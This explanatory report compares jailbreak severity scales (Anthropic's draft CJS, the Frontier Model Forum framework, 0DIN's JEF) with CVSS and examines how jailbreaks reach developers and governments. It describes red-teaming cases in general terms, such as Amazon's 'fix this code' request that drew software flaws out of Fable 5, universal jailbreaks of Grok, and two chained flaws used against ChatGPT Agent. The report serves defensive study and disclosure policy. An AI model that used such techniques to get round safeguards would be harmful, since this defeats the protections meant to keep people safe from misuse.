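In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was, and had no agreed scale for comparing their views. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic concluded from the episode that the industry lacks a consistent way to evaluate and respond to jailbreaks. Anthropic worked on a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early draft on 2 July. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, released a similar scale in November.

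Developers need to rank jailbreaks because they can't prevent all of them. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The proof doesn't address how much harm an attacker could do with any particular jailbreak. A developer with fifty reported jailbreaks still has to decide which to fix first, and a government may have to decide whether one of them justifies taking a model offline.

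### How CVSS rates software flaws

Both scales borrow from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a software vulnerability a score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, owns the system. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) sorts the questions that an assessor answers into four groups:

- Base metrics describe features of the flaw that stay the same over time and for every user, such as how much access an attacker needs beforehand.
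- Threat metrics describe what changes over time, such as whether working exploits exist.
- Environmental metrics describe the user's own circumstances. A flaw matters more on a hospital's main server than on a test machine.
- Supplemental metrics add information without changing the score.

In one of FIRST's examples, an attacker may be able to crash the web server NGINX with a specially made audio or video file, but only after getting privileged access to the machine that runs it. This makes the flaw less serious than one that any visitor to the website could exploit. If the assessor knows nothing about current threats or the user's circumstances, the system uses the worst case for both. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish its vector, a short code that records the answer to each question, so that people who disagree can see which answer to dispute.

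CVSS has given companies a common way to rate the severity of software flaws for nearly two decades, but it is a poor guide to which flaws to patch first. Resilient Cyber cites research which found that choosing which flaws to patch by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. A severe flaw may sit in a system that no attacker can reach, while criminals are exploiting a milder one. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has therefore replaced CVSS-based patching rules for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more of the context. Another system, EPSS, estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

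### Anthropic's draft scale

Under Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), an assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how quickly it could cause harm.

| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | 0 if other tools already offer the same | 4 if the output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
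| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability | Many different targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work it takes to get from the technique to a running attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, or success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Full score if it is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

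Capability gain depends on hacking skill, while ease of weaponization depends on skill with language models. A jailbreak that speeds up expert hackers therefore scores higher on capability gain than one that helps only novices. A jailbreak that produces excellent exploits but takes a very good prompter to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease. False alarms reduce capability gain. If the model reports a hundred flaws and only five are real, the attacker needs the expertise to pick out the five.

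The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds up the four scores, and the total determines whether the jailbreak is CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each of these levels to be several times more serious than the one below.

The assessor may then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the model has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no near-term fix; or the jailbreak is materially worse when combined with other open findings.

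*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. CJS-4 includes a publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 includes a harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a standard database attack that many tutorials explain.

It may seem odd to add up scores for such different things. Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit, and the addition makes sense if each score stands for the logarithm of some underlying quantity. Suppose the expected harm from a jailbreak is roughly a product:

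harm ≈ G × B × W × D

Here G stands for the capability gain, B for the number of tasks, W for the ease of building an attack and D for the chance that an attacker has the technique. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(harm) ≈ log G + log B + log W + log D

On this reading, which is not part of the draft, the stop rule is also necessary. If G is zero, the product is zero, but a plain sum would still give the jailbreak points for being broad, easy and public.

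### The Frontier Model Forum's version

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its *Progress Update* describes arrangements for sharing information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses. Members therefore already had a use for a common severity scale, because a company that learns of a jailbreak this way needs to know how urgent it is.

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 uses much the same four criteria as Anthropic's draft. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each criterion gets a score from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope make up severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. Adding severity and likelihood gives a final rating from low to critical.

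A jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain if it makes the model about as capable of cyberattacks as a version without safeguards. It scores 3 for scope if it works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of deployment, 0 means a skilled person has to steer the model throughout, and 3 means a novice can launch an automated attack with little effort. For ease of discovery, 0 means an attacker would need a lot of money, privileged access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 means anyone can look up the technique.

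The main change from Anthropic's draft is that the Forum uses capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest of the rating. In the draft, capability gain overrides the other axes only when it is zero. A ceiling is useful because adding up the scores can rank a minor jailbreak above a serious one. On the Forum's scale, a jailbreak that barely helps an attacker but is broad, easy and public would score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. One that unlocks everything the model can do, but takes skill to use and is hard to find, might score 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6. Anthropic's draft is open to this problem, and its assessors couldn't correct the result because they can't lower a level.

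The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. It is taking comments until 21 December 2026. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum will test the framework against different jailbreaks. Tom's Hardware finds the two documents strikingly similar but has no confirmation that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

### Log4Shell before and after publication

Log4Shell, which became known in December 2021, is a flaw in the Java logging library log4j. When log4j recorded specially crafted text, it could contact an outside server and run whatever code the server supplied, as *Log4shell* explains. An attacker could therefore take over a machine by getting it to log a single line. The flaw's CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum, according to *CVSS*, a set of study notes by 51n5337 and #Dab.

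Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding the Log4Shell flaw in December 2021 and again today. In 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak gives an attacker a new capability and gets a serious rating. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and is rated CJS-0. The model does the same thing in both cases, and the CVSS base score stays the same because it describes the flaw itself. The CJS rating changes only because the other available tools have changed, so it means little without a date.

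The example also shows why assessors need discretion to raise a level. A technique that could find only Log4Shell would score zero for breadth and, if a trusted researcher kept it confidential, zero for discoverability. Those are two of the four axes, yet the model would have found one of the most serious flaws in years. Anthropic's exception for new critical flaws in widely used software covers this case.

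### The Amazon jailbreak scored on different assumptions

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to reveal flaws by asking it to "fix this code", then turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps. On the Forum's scale, 1 seems a fair score for scope, because the request worked on several programs but only for one kind of task. Ease of deployment might get 2, since the request took no skill but the later steps took some work. Ease of discovery gets 3 now that the wording has been in the news. These scores and the three assumptions about capability gain are illustrative.

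| Component | Weaker models can do the same | Fable 5 finds slightly more | The jailbreak unlocks everything Fable 5 can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Capability scope | Irrelevant | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Irrelevant | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of discovery | Irrelevant | 3 | 3 |
| Total | No significant rating | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

An assessor could reasonably score scope or deployment a point higher or lower, which would change the total by a point or two. Raising capability gain from 0 to 1 takes the jailbreak from no significant rating to 7 points, although the Forum's ceiling should keep the final rating lower than that total suggests. Anthropic's draft has the same threshold, so a jailbreak with a capability gain of 0 is CJS-0, and with any higher gain the other three axes count in full.

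Anthropic's retest supports the score of 0, at least for the flaws described in Amazon's report. But the draft's rules count false alarms, so a score of 1 remains possible until Anthropic publishes how reliably the weaker models found those flaws. A score of 3 would need evidence from much harder code.

On 12 June, before the retest, an honest assessor would have had to give capability gain a range instead of a single score. The scale could not have settled the dispute that day, but by using it both sides would have seen that the important comparison was to put the same requests to other models. With only a few programs to check, that test is fairly quick.

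The case also shows a contradiction in Anthropic's draft. While Amazon's report was private, the technique qualified for both a full discoverability score, because the wording was so easy to find, and a zero, because a trusted reporter was keeping it confidential. The Forum's definition of zero, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends only on the money, access and infrastructure an attacker would need. This is better because somebody else could think of an obvious phrase even if one company keeps it confidential.

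### 0DIN's formula

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, has its own score, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF). 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* also cites CVSS as the inspiration, but the formula measures something quite different:

JEF = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.30 × RT + 0.30 × FD)

BV is the share of vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, and BM is the share of models. RT is the share of subjects to which an attacker can adapt the technique. FD, or fidelity, measures how much prohibited content the answers contain. In the worked example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a jailbreak affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works for 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%:

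10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

A jailbreak that works perfectly on every subject, but only against one model from one of the five vendors, scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.30 + 0.30) = 6.65. This is slightly less than 0DIN's example, even if that model is by far the most dangerous of the ten. The formula has no term for how capable the model is or for what an attacker could get elsewhere.

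Anthropic's retest could therefore push the two scores in opposite directions. If "fix this code" affects only Fable 5, the vendor and model terms contribute 0.65 points to its JEF score. If the same request works on all ten models, they contribute 4. The fact that brings the CJS level down to zero would then add 3.35 points to the JEF score. (This assumes that 0DIN counts a model as affected even if it would have answered without any trick.)

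0DIN's approach suits a bounty programme that deals with many vendors and must determine how many to warn. It would be a bad basis for restricting a particular model, because it cannot show whether the restriction would take anything away from an attacker.

### Who decides the score

Developers are usually in the best position to score capability gain, because they can run the jailbroken model, the unrestricted model and older models on the same tasks. They also have the most to lose from a high score. Anthropic's rule against lowering a level stops a company from arguing a high total down afterwards. But it doesn't stop the company from giving capability gain a low score at the start, and a score of zero ends the assessment.

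A developer can also leave a finding unrated by denying that it is a jailbreak. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, a security researcher publicly claimed to have broken its safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the model's safety classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic may well have been right, but it was judging its own product.

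Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own vulnerability scores, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintain the scale. OWASP is developing a scoring system for AI flaws in general, called AIVSS. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project, so he is not neutral on the question. Other founding members come from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, NIST and the National Security Agency. Moving the scale to OWASP would therefore reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. It would still be an improvement on the Forum, which its director described to Congress as industry-supported (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*).

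If developers don't hand the grading to an independent body, they could at least adopt FIRST's rule on vectors and publish all four scores with every rating, along with the date, the comparison models and how often each one succeeded. Outsiders could then check some of the claims about what publicly available models can do, though they could not repeat a test of a secret jailbreak.

### A baseline that keeps rising

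The capability gain from a given jailbreak falls as other models improve. Suppose five developers release equally powerful models a month apart, and the same jailbreak works on all of them. It might be rated critical for the first model, but it scores zero for the fifth, even though criminals can now do things that nobody could do half a year earlier. Each rating is defensible, since fixing only the fifth model would not stop anyone, but the latest rating alone does not show how much the danger has grown.

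A jailbreak's score depends heavily on what counts as already available to attackers. Anthropic's draft mentions scanners, public exploit tools and "comparable publicly deployed resources", but doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts if its safeguards are cheap to break. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 at an average cost of $58, and the subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calls frontier AI only as safe as its weakest model. If a jailbroken Grok counts towards the baseline, one developer's weak safeguards lower the scores of jailbreaks at every other company and give those companies less reason to fix them. Excluding it would make the scale overstate what an attacker gains.

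The first option describes the attacker's real choices more accurately, so it seems better for deciding how urgent a repair is. To keep a record of the overall danger, the scales could be modeled on CVSS, which separates the constant features of a flaw from those that change. A rating could record what the jailbroken model did, such as writing a working exploit for a difficult flaw, and list the capability gain separately with a date.

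### Small gains and missing harms

Serious cyberattacks take many steps. A jailbreak that helps only slightly with one step will get a low score, but several such jailbreaks together may help a great deal. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent combined two flaws that had looked useless, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn in AI Frontiers that limited jailbreaks in high-risk domains are still dangerous. Anthropic's draft gives extra points to a technique that covers many tasks and lets assessors raise the level when findings combine. This works only if developers keep track of minor findings, including those scored zero, so that they notice when two can be combined. The Forum says that a zero doesn't make a jailbreak harmless and that developers should handle it through their normal procedures, but it would be safer to reassess all open findings together from time to time.

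Neither scale has an axis for what the model is connected to. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. Microsoft, as reported by Kumari, similarly says that companies should judge an incident by its consequences and not by the technique alone. The developer doesn't know every customer's set-up, so each customer would have to adjust the rating for its own, as CVSS lets users do with its environmental metrics. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to bother, because most never did it for CVSS.

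Both scales also cover only cyberattacks, so neither has a level for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent. Anthropic has a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, but its definition of a universal jailbreak doesn't grade severity. 0DIN's score covers more kinds of harm, including drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations, according to Thal (2026) in *JEF Framework Expansion*. However, it grades how much prohibited content a model produces, not how much an attacker gains.

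Starting with cyber is practical because an assessor can give the same code to several models and run the exploits they write to see which work. Nobody can safely do the same with instructions for growing a pathogen, and FAR.AI's outside experts sometimes disagreed about how harmful a chemistry request was. A biological attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill, so a scale for biology would have to measure how much work remains for the attacker after the model has answered.

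## How a jailbreak is reported to the developer

Developers can rate and fix only the jailbreaks they know about, so they need outsiders to report the ones they find. Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. She can't safely post it online, because other people could use it before the developer blocks it. The places she can send it, and the terms for doing so, depend on who made the model and what kind of harm the prompt enables.

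In August 2024, Anthropic began testing a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. No technology company had such a process at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic invited hackers to look for universal jailbreaks through HackerOne. In a later round, they attacked classifiers that the company had not yet released, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

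### Routes at five developers

Anthropic's Model Safety Bug Bounty, which now runs all year, rewards universal jailbreaks that get detailed information about biological threats past the company's Constitutional Classifiers. Researchers apply, and those Anthropic accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement. They then receive a set of harmful biology questions and free access to Anthropic's most advanced model with its live classifiers. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. Its staff grade the answers with an internal rubric, at the company's sole discretion.

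OpenAI has moved towards a similar arrangement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) gave applicants three weeks to sign up and offered $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got the model to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same prize for five biology questions and kept applications open for two months. In July, OpenAI (2026) made this a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign an NDA.

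Both current programmes ask for biological jailbreaks only. A researcher whose prompt unlocks instructions for a nerve agent would not clearly qualify for either.

OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, but jailbreaks are out of scope. OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy (OpenAI, 2026). It does not want reports that a model used rude language or repeated something a search engine would find.

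Anthropic likewise excludes jailbreaks from its ordinary security bounty, but anyone can email a jailbreak of any kind to a separate address, and the company asks for enough detail for staff to reproduce the problem. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives another address for the same purpose. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, but does not make clear whether this covers emails about jailbreaks.

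Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's essay in AI Frontiers. Google relies on feedback tools inside its products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in her country. Google does not acknowledge the thumbs-down, and it warns that the form does not guarantee action. Neither tool lets her describe her method, so she can report one bad answer but not that the same prompt works on hundreds of questions.

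| Route | Who can use it | NDA | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Model Safety Bug Bounty (biology) | Accepted applicants | Yes | Up to $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic: HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | No | None | Allowed once the finder and Anthropic agree on timing |
| Anthropic: email for other jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | No separate rule for jailbreaks |
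| OpenAI: Bio Bounty Program | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000, or less for partial success | The NDA covers all findings |
| OpenAI: Safety Bug Bounty | Public programme | Not stated | Case by case, since jailbreaks are normally out of scope | Not stated |
| Google: feedback tools | Any user | No | None | No process |
| Meta | Jailbreaks excluded from its programme | | | |
| SpaceXAI: email for model problems | Anyone | None mentioned | Outside the bounty | Not stated |

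In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers' safety practices, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. These grades cover much more than reporting channels, so a researcher who has jailbroken Gemini can infer little from Google's C+ about how the company would handle a report.

### Anthropic's open and closed programmes

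Anthropic announced its programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks on 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted its controls on Fable 5. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing an NDA, and may tell other affected developers about it. Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor its most important reporting channels around the clock, and that it would start deploying measures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. The programme is for techniques that unlock cyber capabilities. Anthropic does not try to prevent tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, because it publishes them.

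The biology bounty has much stricter confidentiality rules. Participants may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but not much else. They need Anthropic's consent to reveal a jailbreak, even after the company has fixed it. Anthropic may keep, share or publish their submissions indefinitely.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic badly needed to show that it handled reports of cyber jailbreaks well, and nothing comparable had happened in biology. The timing supports this explanation, but there is also a safety reason to treat the two fields differently. If a leaked prompt helps someone find a software flaw, the program's maintainers can still patch it, but people's vulnerability to a pathogen can't be patched in the same way. This would justify tighter control over biological prompts, though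 not necessarily a permanent ban on discussing them.

One weakness of the open programme is that it pays nothing. Anthropic itself has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on the black market. An honest researcher skilled enough to find a serious cyber jailbreak could also reasonably decide to look for flaws in servers instead, since ordinary security bounties do pay.

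### Do these arrangements suppress findings?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that many developers offer no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, that those with a channel demand too much secrecy, and that developers grade the reports themselves. As a result, a researcher who finds a jailbreak may never report it, or may report it and then be unable to tell anyone else.

Barton-Cooper writes that in October 2025 he emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI's safety address. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, and has personal contacts at several of them. He writes that developers listen but dispute the severity of findings, set their own timetables for updates and do not guarantee that they will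 act. A student without such contacts would probably have less success.

Barton-Cooper's story is useful evidence, but it concerns only one email to one company. The automated reply does not prove that nobody read his report, since a developer can fix a flaw without telling the person who found it. FAR.AI might also gain work if developers had to pay outsiders to grade jailbreaks. The complaint about missing channels has broader support, because the survey by Piao and colleagues found no reporting channel at more than a third of AI vendors.

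The argument about NDAs is stronger because it rests on the companies' own terms. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications", according to the essay, and Anthropic's terms expressly include resolved jailbreaks. The number of findings these terms keep from the public is harder to establish. The essay cites users of the Hacker News forum who criticised OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One wrote that signing an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". These comments show that some people dislike the terms, but not that any of them had a jailbreak to report.

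Testers who don't join the bounty programmes can still publish. FAR.AI released its comparison of four models, and UK AISI has reported universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's models. But these organisations have their own funding and reputations. An individual who needs the money, or wants to use the model without risking a ban, has a much stronger reason to accept the NDA.

Developers who grade reports themselves have an incentive to give low grades, and some Hacker News users complained that participants have no recourse if OpenAI rejects a submission. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an expert to apply, and ideally to let an independent expert hear appeals. The developer's leadership would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would include it in published statistics. A very detailed biology rubric might show an attacker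 which steps matter most, so the expert may need to see more of it than the public does.

The authors also suggest that developers may ignore reports because they fear that a record of a known danger will help people sue them. They point out that OpenAI supported a bill in April 2026 to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and later withdrew its support. This shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it or any other developer ignored a jailbreak for that reason. Ignoring a report would also give a developer little legal protection, because the researcher would still have a copy of the email.

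### Secrecy before and after a fix

Developers have a good reason to demand secrecy until they have blocked a jailbreak, because anyone who can copy a published prompt may be able to use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree and would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they object to secrecy with no end date.

The comparison with ordinary software only partly supports them. Once a user installs a good patch, the flaw is gone from that machine. A retrained classifier is less reliable, because a different wording might still get past it. The same prompt might also work on another company's model, or on a downloadable one, and nobody can recall the copies people already have. The case for keeping a jailbreak prompt secret after a fix is therefore stronger than the case for keeping an old software exploit secret.

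However, this justifies withholding the prompt, not hiding that the jailbreak existed. If a researcher says that she reported a universal jailbreak in March and the developer blocked it in June, customers and officials learn how long the safeguards were broken, while an attacker learns almost nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let her publish this much detail once the jailbreak is fixed or an agreed period has passed, and tell governments and other affected developers earlier.

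Anthropic sets deadlines for the software maintainers to whom it reports flaws, and the deadline for serious flaws will soon be 30 days. It could also set a date after which whoever found a jailbreak may say that it existed and whether the company has fixed it. Publishing a working biological jailbreak after 30 days would still be reckless if the developer had not blocked it.

### Google's objection

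Google's premise that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix is partly right. Even Anthropic, which does run disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to them.

A report can be useful even if the underlying weakness takes years to fix. In the meantime, the developer can block the reported version of the jailbreak, add it to the training data for its classifiers, and test later models against it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company checked that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. OpenAI does not say there how many came from bounty hunters.

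Google's argument is stronger for ordinary bad answers. A model that is sometimes rude or too agreeable has no single fault to repair, and a public programme could receive thousands of such complaints. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* requires a security vulnerability to be widely recognised as undesirable, to give malicious users meaningful help, and to have a specific and feasible fix. It puts most behavioural problems in a different category, but counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities and provides for telling the developer before publication. Google could make the same distinction and accept reports of universal jailbreaks without accepting every complaint about Gemini.

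FAR.AI's test gives Google another reason to reconsider its policy on jailbreak reports. The test found no universal jailbreaks in the flagship models of Anthropic and OpenAI, which pay for reports of them, and hundreds in those of Google and SpaceXAI, which do not. Four companies are too few to show that bounties caused the difference, since a developer that spends heavily on safeguards is also more likely to run a bounty. But the result strongly suggests that Google could learn something from outside reports.

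### Safe harbour

Developers' terms usually forbid the requests a researcher has to make, so she can get into trouble before she has anything to report. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise a legal and a technical safe harbour. The first would protect people from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure rules, and the second would protect their accounts from suspension.

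The technical promise may matter more in practice. Researchers can't test ChatGPT or Claude without access, and a system that monitors for dangerous requests can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal. Longpre and colleagues report that companies had already suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. They propose that trusted universities or non-profits decide which researchers get protected accounts, or that developers give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

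The paper also reports that some researchers choose milder attacks to avoid repercussions, or share their results only with close contacts. Others believe that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into the company's access programmes. These observations come from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so they are weak evidence of how common the problems are.

In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, which it defined as work to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw. Longpre and colleagues extend the idea to testing for any model behaviour that a developer's usage policy forbids. It is unclear whether the department would treat extracting weapons instructions from a chatbot as security research. Its guidance covers only criminal charges, so a company could still sue a researcher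 or close her account.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) presents a paper by 34 authors from machine learning, law, security, social science and policy. The paper's conference version, *Position* (Longpre et al., 2025), calls for disclosure programmes with a broad scope and legal protection (safe harbour) for researchers, a better way of passing reports to everyone affected, standard report forms, and clear rules of engagement. With a standard form, researchers would not have to write a separate report for each company, and with clear rules they would know beforehand which tests were allowed.

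Developers have adopted only some of this. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its security policy, but reserves the right to decide what counts as good faith. The policy excludes red-teaming of models, even though it invites people to email jailbreaks, so a researcher who emails one can't be sure the promise covers her. The policy also doesn't guarantee that her account will stay open.

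The closed biology bounty comes closer to a technical safe harbour, because participants get a version of the model for authorised red-teaming. But it protects only people whom Anthropic admits and who sign the NDA. OpenAI's announcements of its safety and biology bounties mention neither kind of safe harbour, although the programmes' full rules may contain one. Anthropic could easily improve its policy by stating that its legal promise also covers jailbreaks sent to its published addresses. Protecting accounts is harder, because a criminal could also claim to be a researcher, but universities could help by vouching for their staff.

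### One jailbreak, several developers

Longpre et al. warn that jailbreaks can transfer from one provider's models to another's. Suppose our researcher's prompt works on Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. If she submits it to Anthropic's biology bounty, she needs consent before describing it to OpenAI. If she starts with OpenAI, its NDA covers her findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it legally unclear whether she could warn the remaining developers. She would be wise to contact all four before signing anything.

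Anthropic takes a much better position on ordinary security flaws. It says that researchers may report similar flaws to other organisations and that it will "never attempt to restrict such disclosures". Its 2025 policy even asks them to report separately to each affected AI service. The open cyber programme gives finders the same freedom, so Anthropic could extend that freedom to biology under a principle it already applies.

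Publication is also harder when several developers share a weakness. A researcher who publishes as soon as the first developer has fixed it exposes the others, but if she waits for all of them, the slowest can delay publication for years. The developers need someone to set a common embargo with a deadline.

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its members. It seems well suited to urgent cases, because the companies can exchange dangerous details in private and have the staff to act on them. But a researcher who reports a jailbreak to one developer has to rely on that developer to tell the others, and developers outside the Forum may not be told. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for public information on how much the members use the agreement, which outsiders can't otherwise tell.

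Researchers can use FLARE-AI to report AI vulnerabilities without going to a developer first. This open-source tool, released in July 2026 by researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon, sends reports directly into the coordination process at CERT/CC, which can contact several vendors about one flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the workshop version of the 2025 paper, proposed a similar idea, coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers at once.

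FLARE-AI is at an early stage, and it works only if developers choose to respond. CERT/CC can forward a jailbreak report to Google, but Google still considers such reports unsuited to a disclosure programme. Even so, a report from an established coordinator would be harder to overlook than an email from a stranger.

### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse, separate from the US government's clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, to take over the whole process. A researcher would prove her identity and submit the jailbreak once, at any time of year. The new clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak against a common rubric, with specialists checking whether the model's answers were really dangerous. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set an embargo long enough for a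 reasonable repair.

During the embargo, the clearinghouse would help developers share fixes, for instance by hosting data for training classifiers. Afterwards, it would help the researcher publish and receive credit, and pay her from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. These figures would be more useful than a developer's statement that its testers found nothing, because outsiders could see whether a company was improving.

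The plan would solve several problems at once, but it has risks that the essay does not discuss in much detail. A collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would be a very attractive target for thieves, so the clearinghouse would need strong security and should probably delete what it no longer needs. Its graders might also have to read accurate instructions for biological weapons, so few people could safely do the job.

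Developers would help write the rubric and pay the bounties, which would give them some influence over the results. They could reduce that influence by committing money several years in advance and leaving individual grades to the clearinghouse. Funding would still be voluntary, so a company that disliked its published repair times could stop paying or refuse to join. The clearinghouse could continue to send that company reports and publish how long it took to respond, but could not force the company to fix anything.

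## How findings reach governments

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearinghouse that would tell governments about a jailbreak at the same time as the affected developers. At present, officials may learn of a finding in any of four ways, and how they learn of it affects how much they know when they have to act.

| Route | Recipient and timing | Detail | What the government can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
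| A government institute tests the model | The institute itself, often before release | Its own complete results | Help the developer with a fix, then test the fix |
| The developer reports | Officials the developer has agreed to notify, after it has looked into the finding | Whatever the developer shares | Test the new safeguards or ask for stronger ones |
| Somebody else reports | Any official the finder can reach, possibly before the developer knows | Anything from a phone call to a full report | Coordinate a repair, or put pressure on the developer |
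| A law requires a report or an audit | The regulator that the law names, by a fixed deadline | Set by the law | Demand more information and, under some laws, impose fines or restrict the model |

How a finding reaches a government can affect the reaction as much as the finding itself. According to CNAS, Anthropic reported in Fable 5's model card that UK AISI developed a jailbreak that worked in single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. UK AISI knew exactly what its technique did, and no public crisis followed. The US government restricted the model over a jailbreak from Amazon, which Amazon's chief executive had reportedly raised on a call about something else. US officials clearly had less information about that jailbreak than UK AISI had about its own. CNAS doesn't say how harmful the answers in the British test were, so the two findings can't be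 ranked by severity.

### The plan for early government access

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, ten days before the directive on Fable 5. The order contains the plan that became known as a 30-day review by the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

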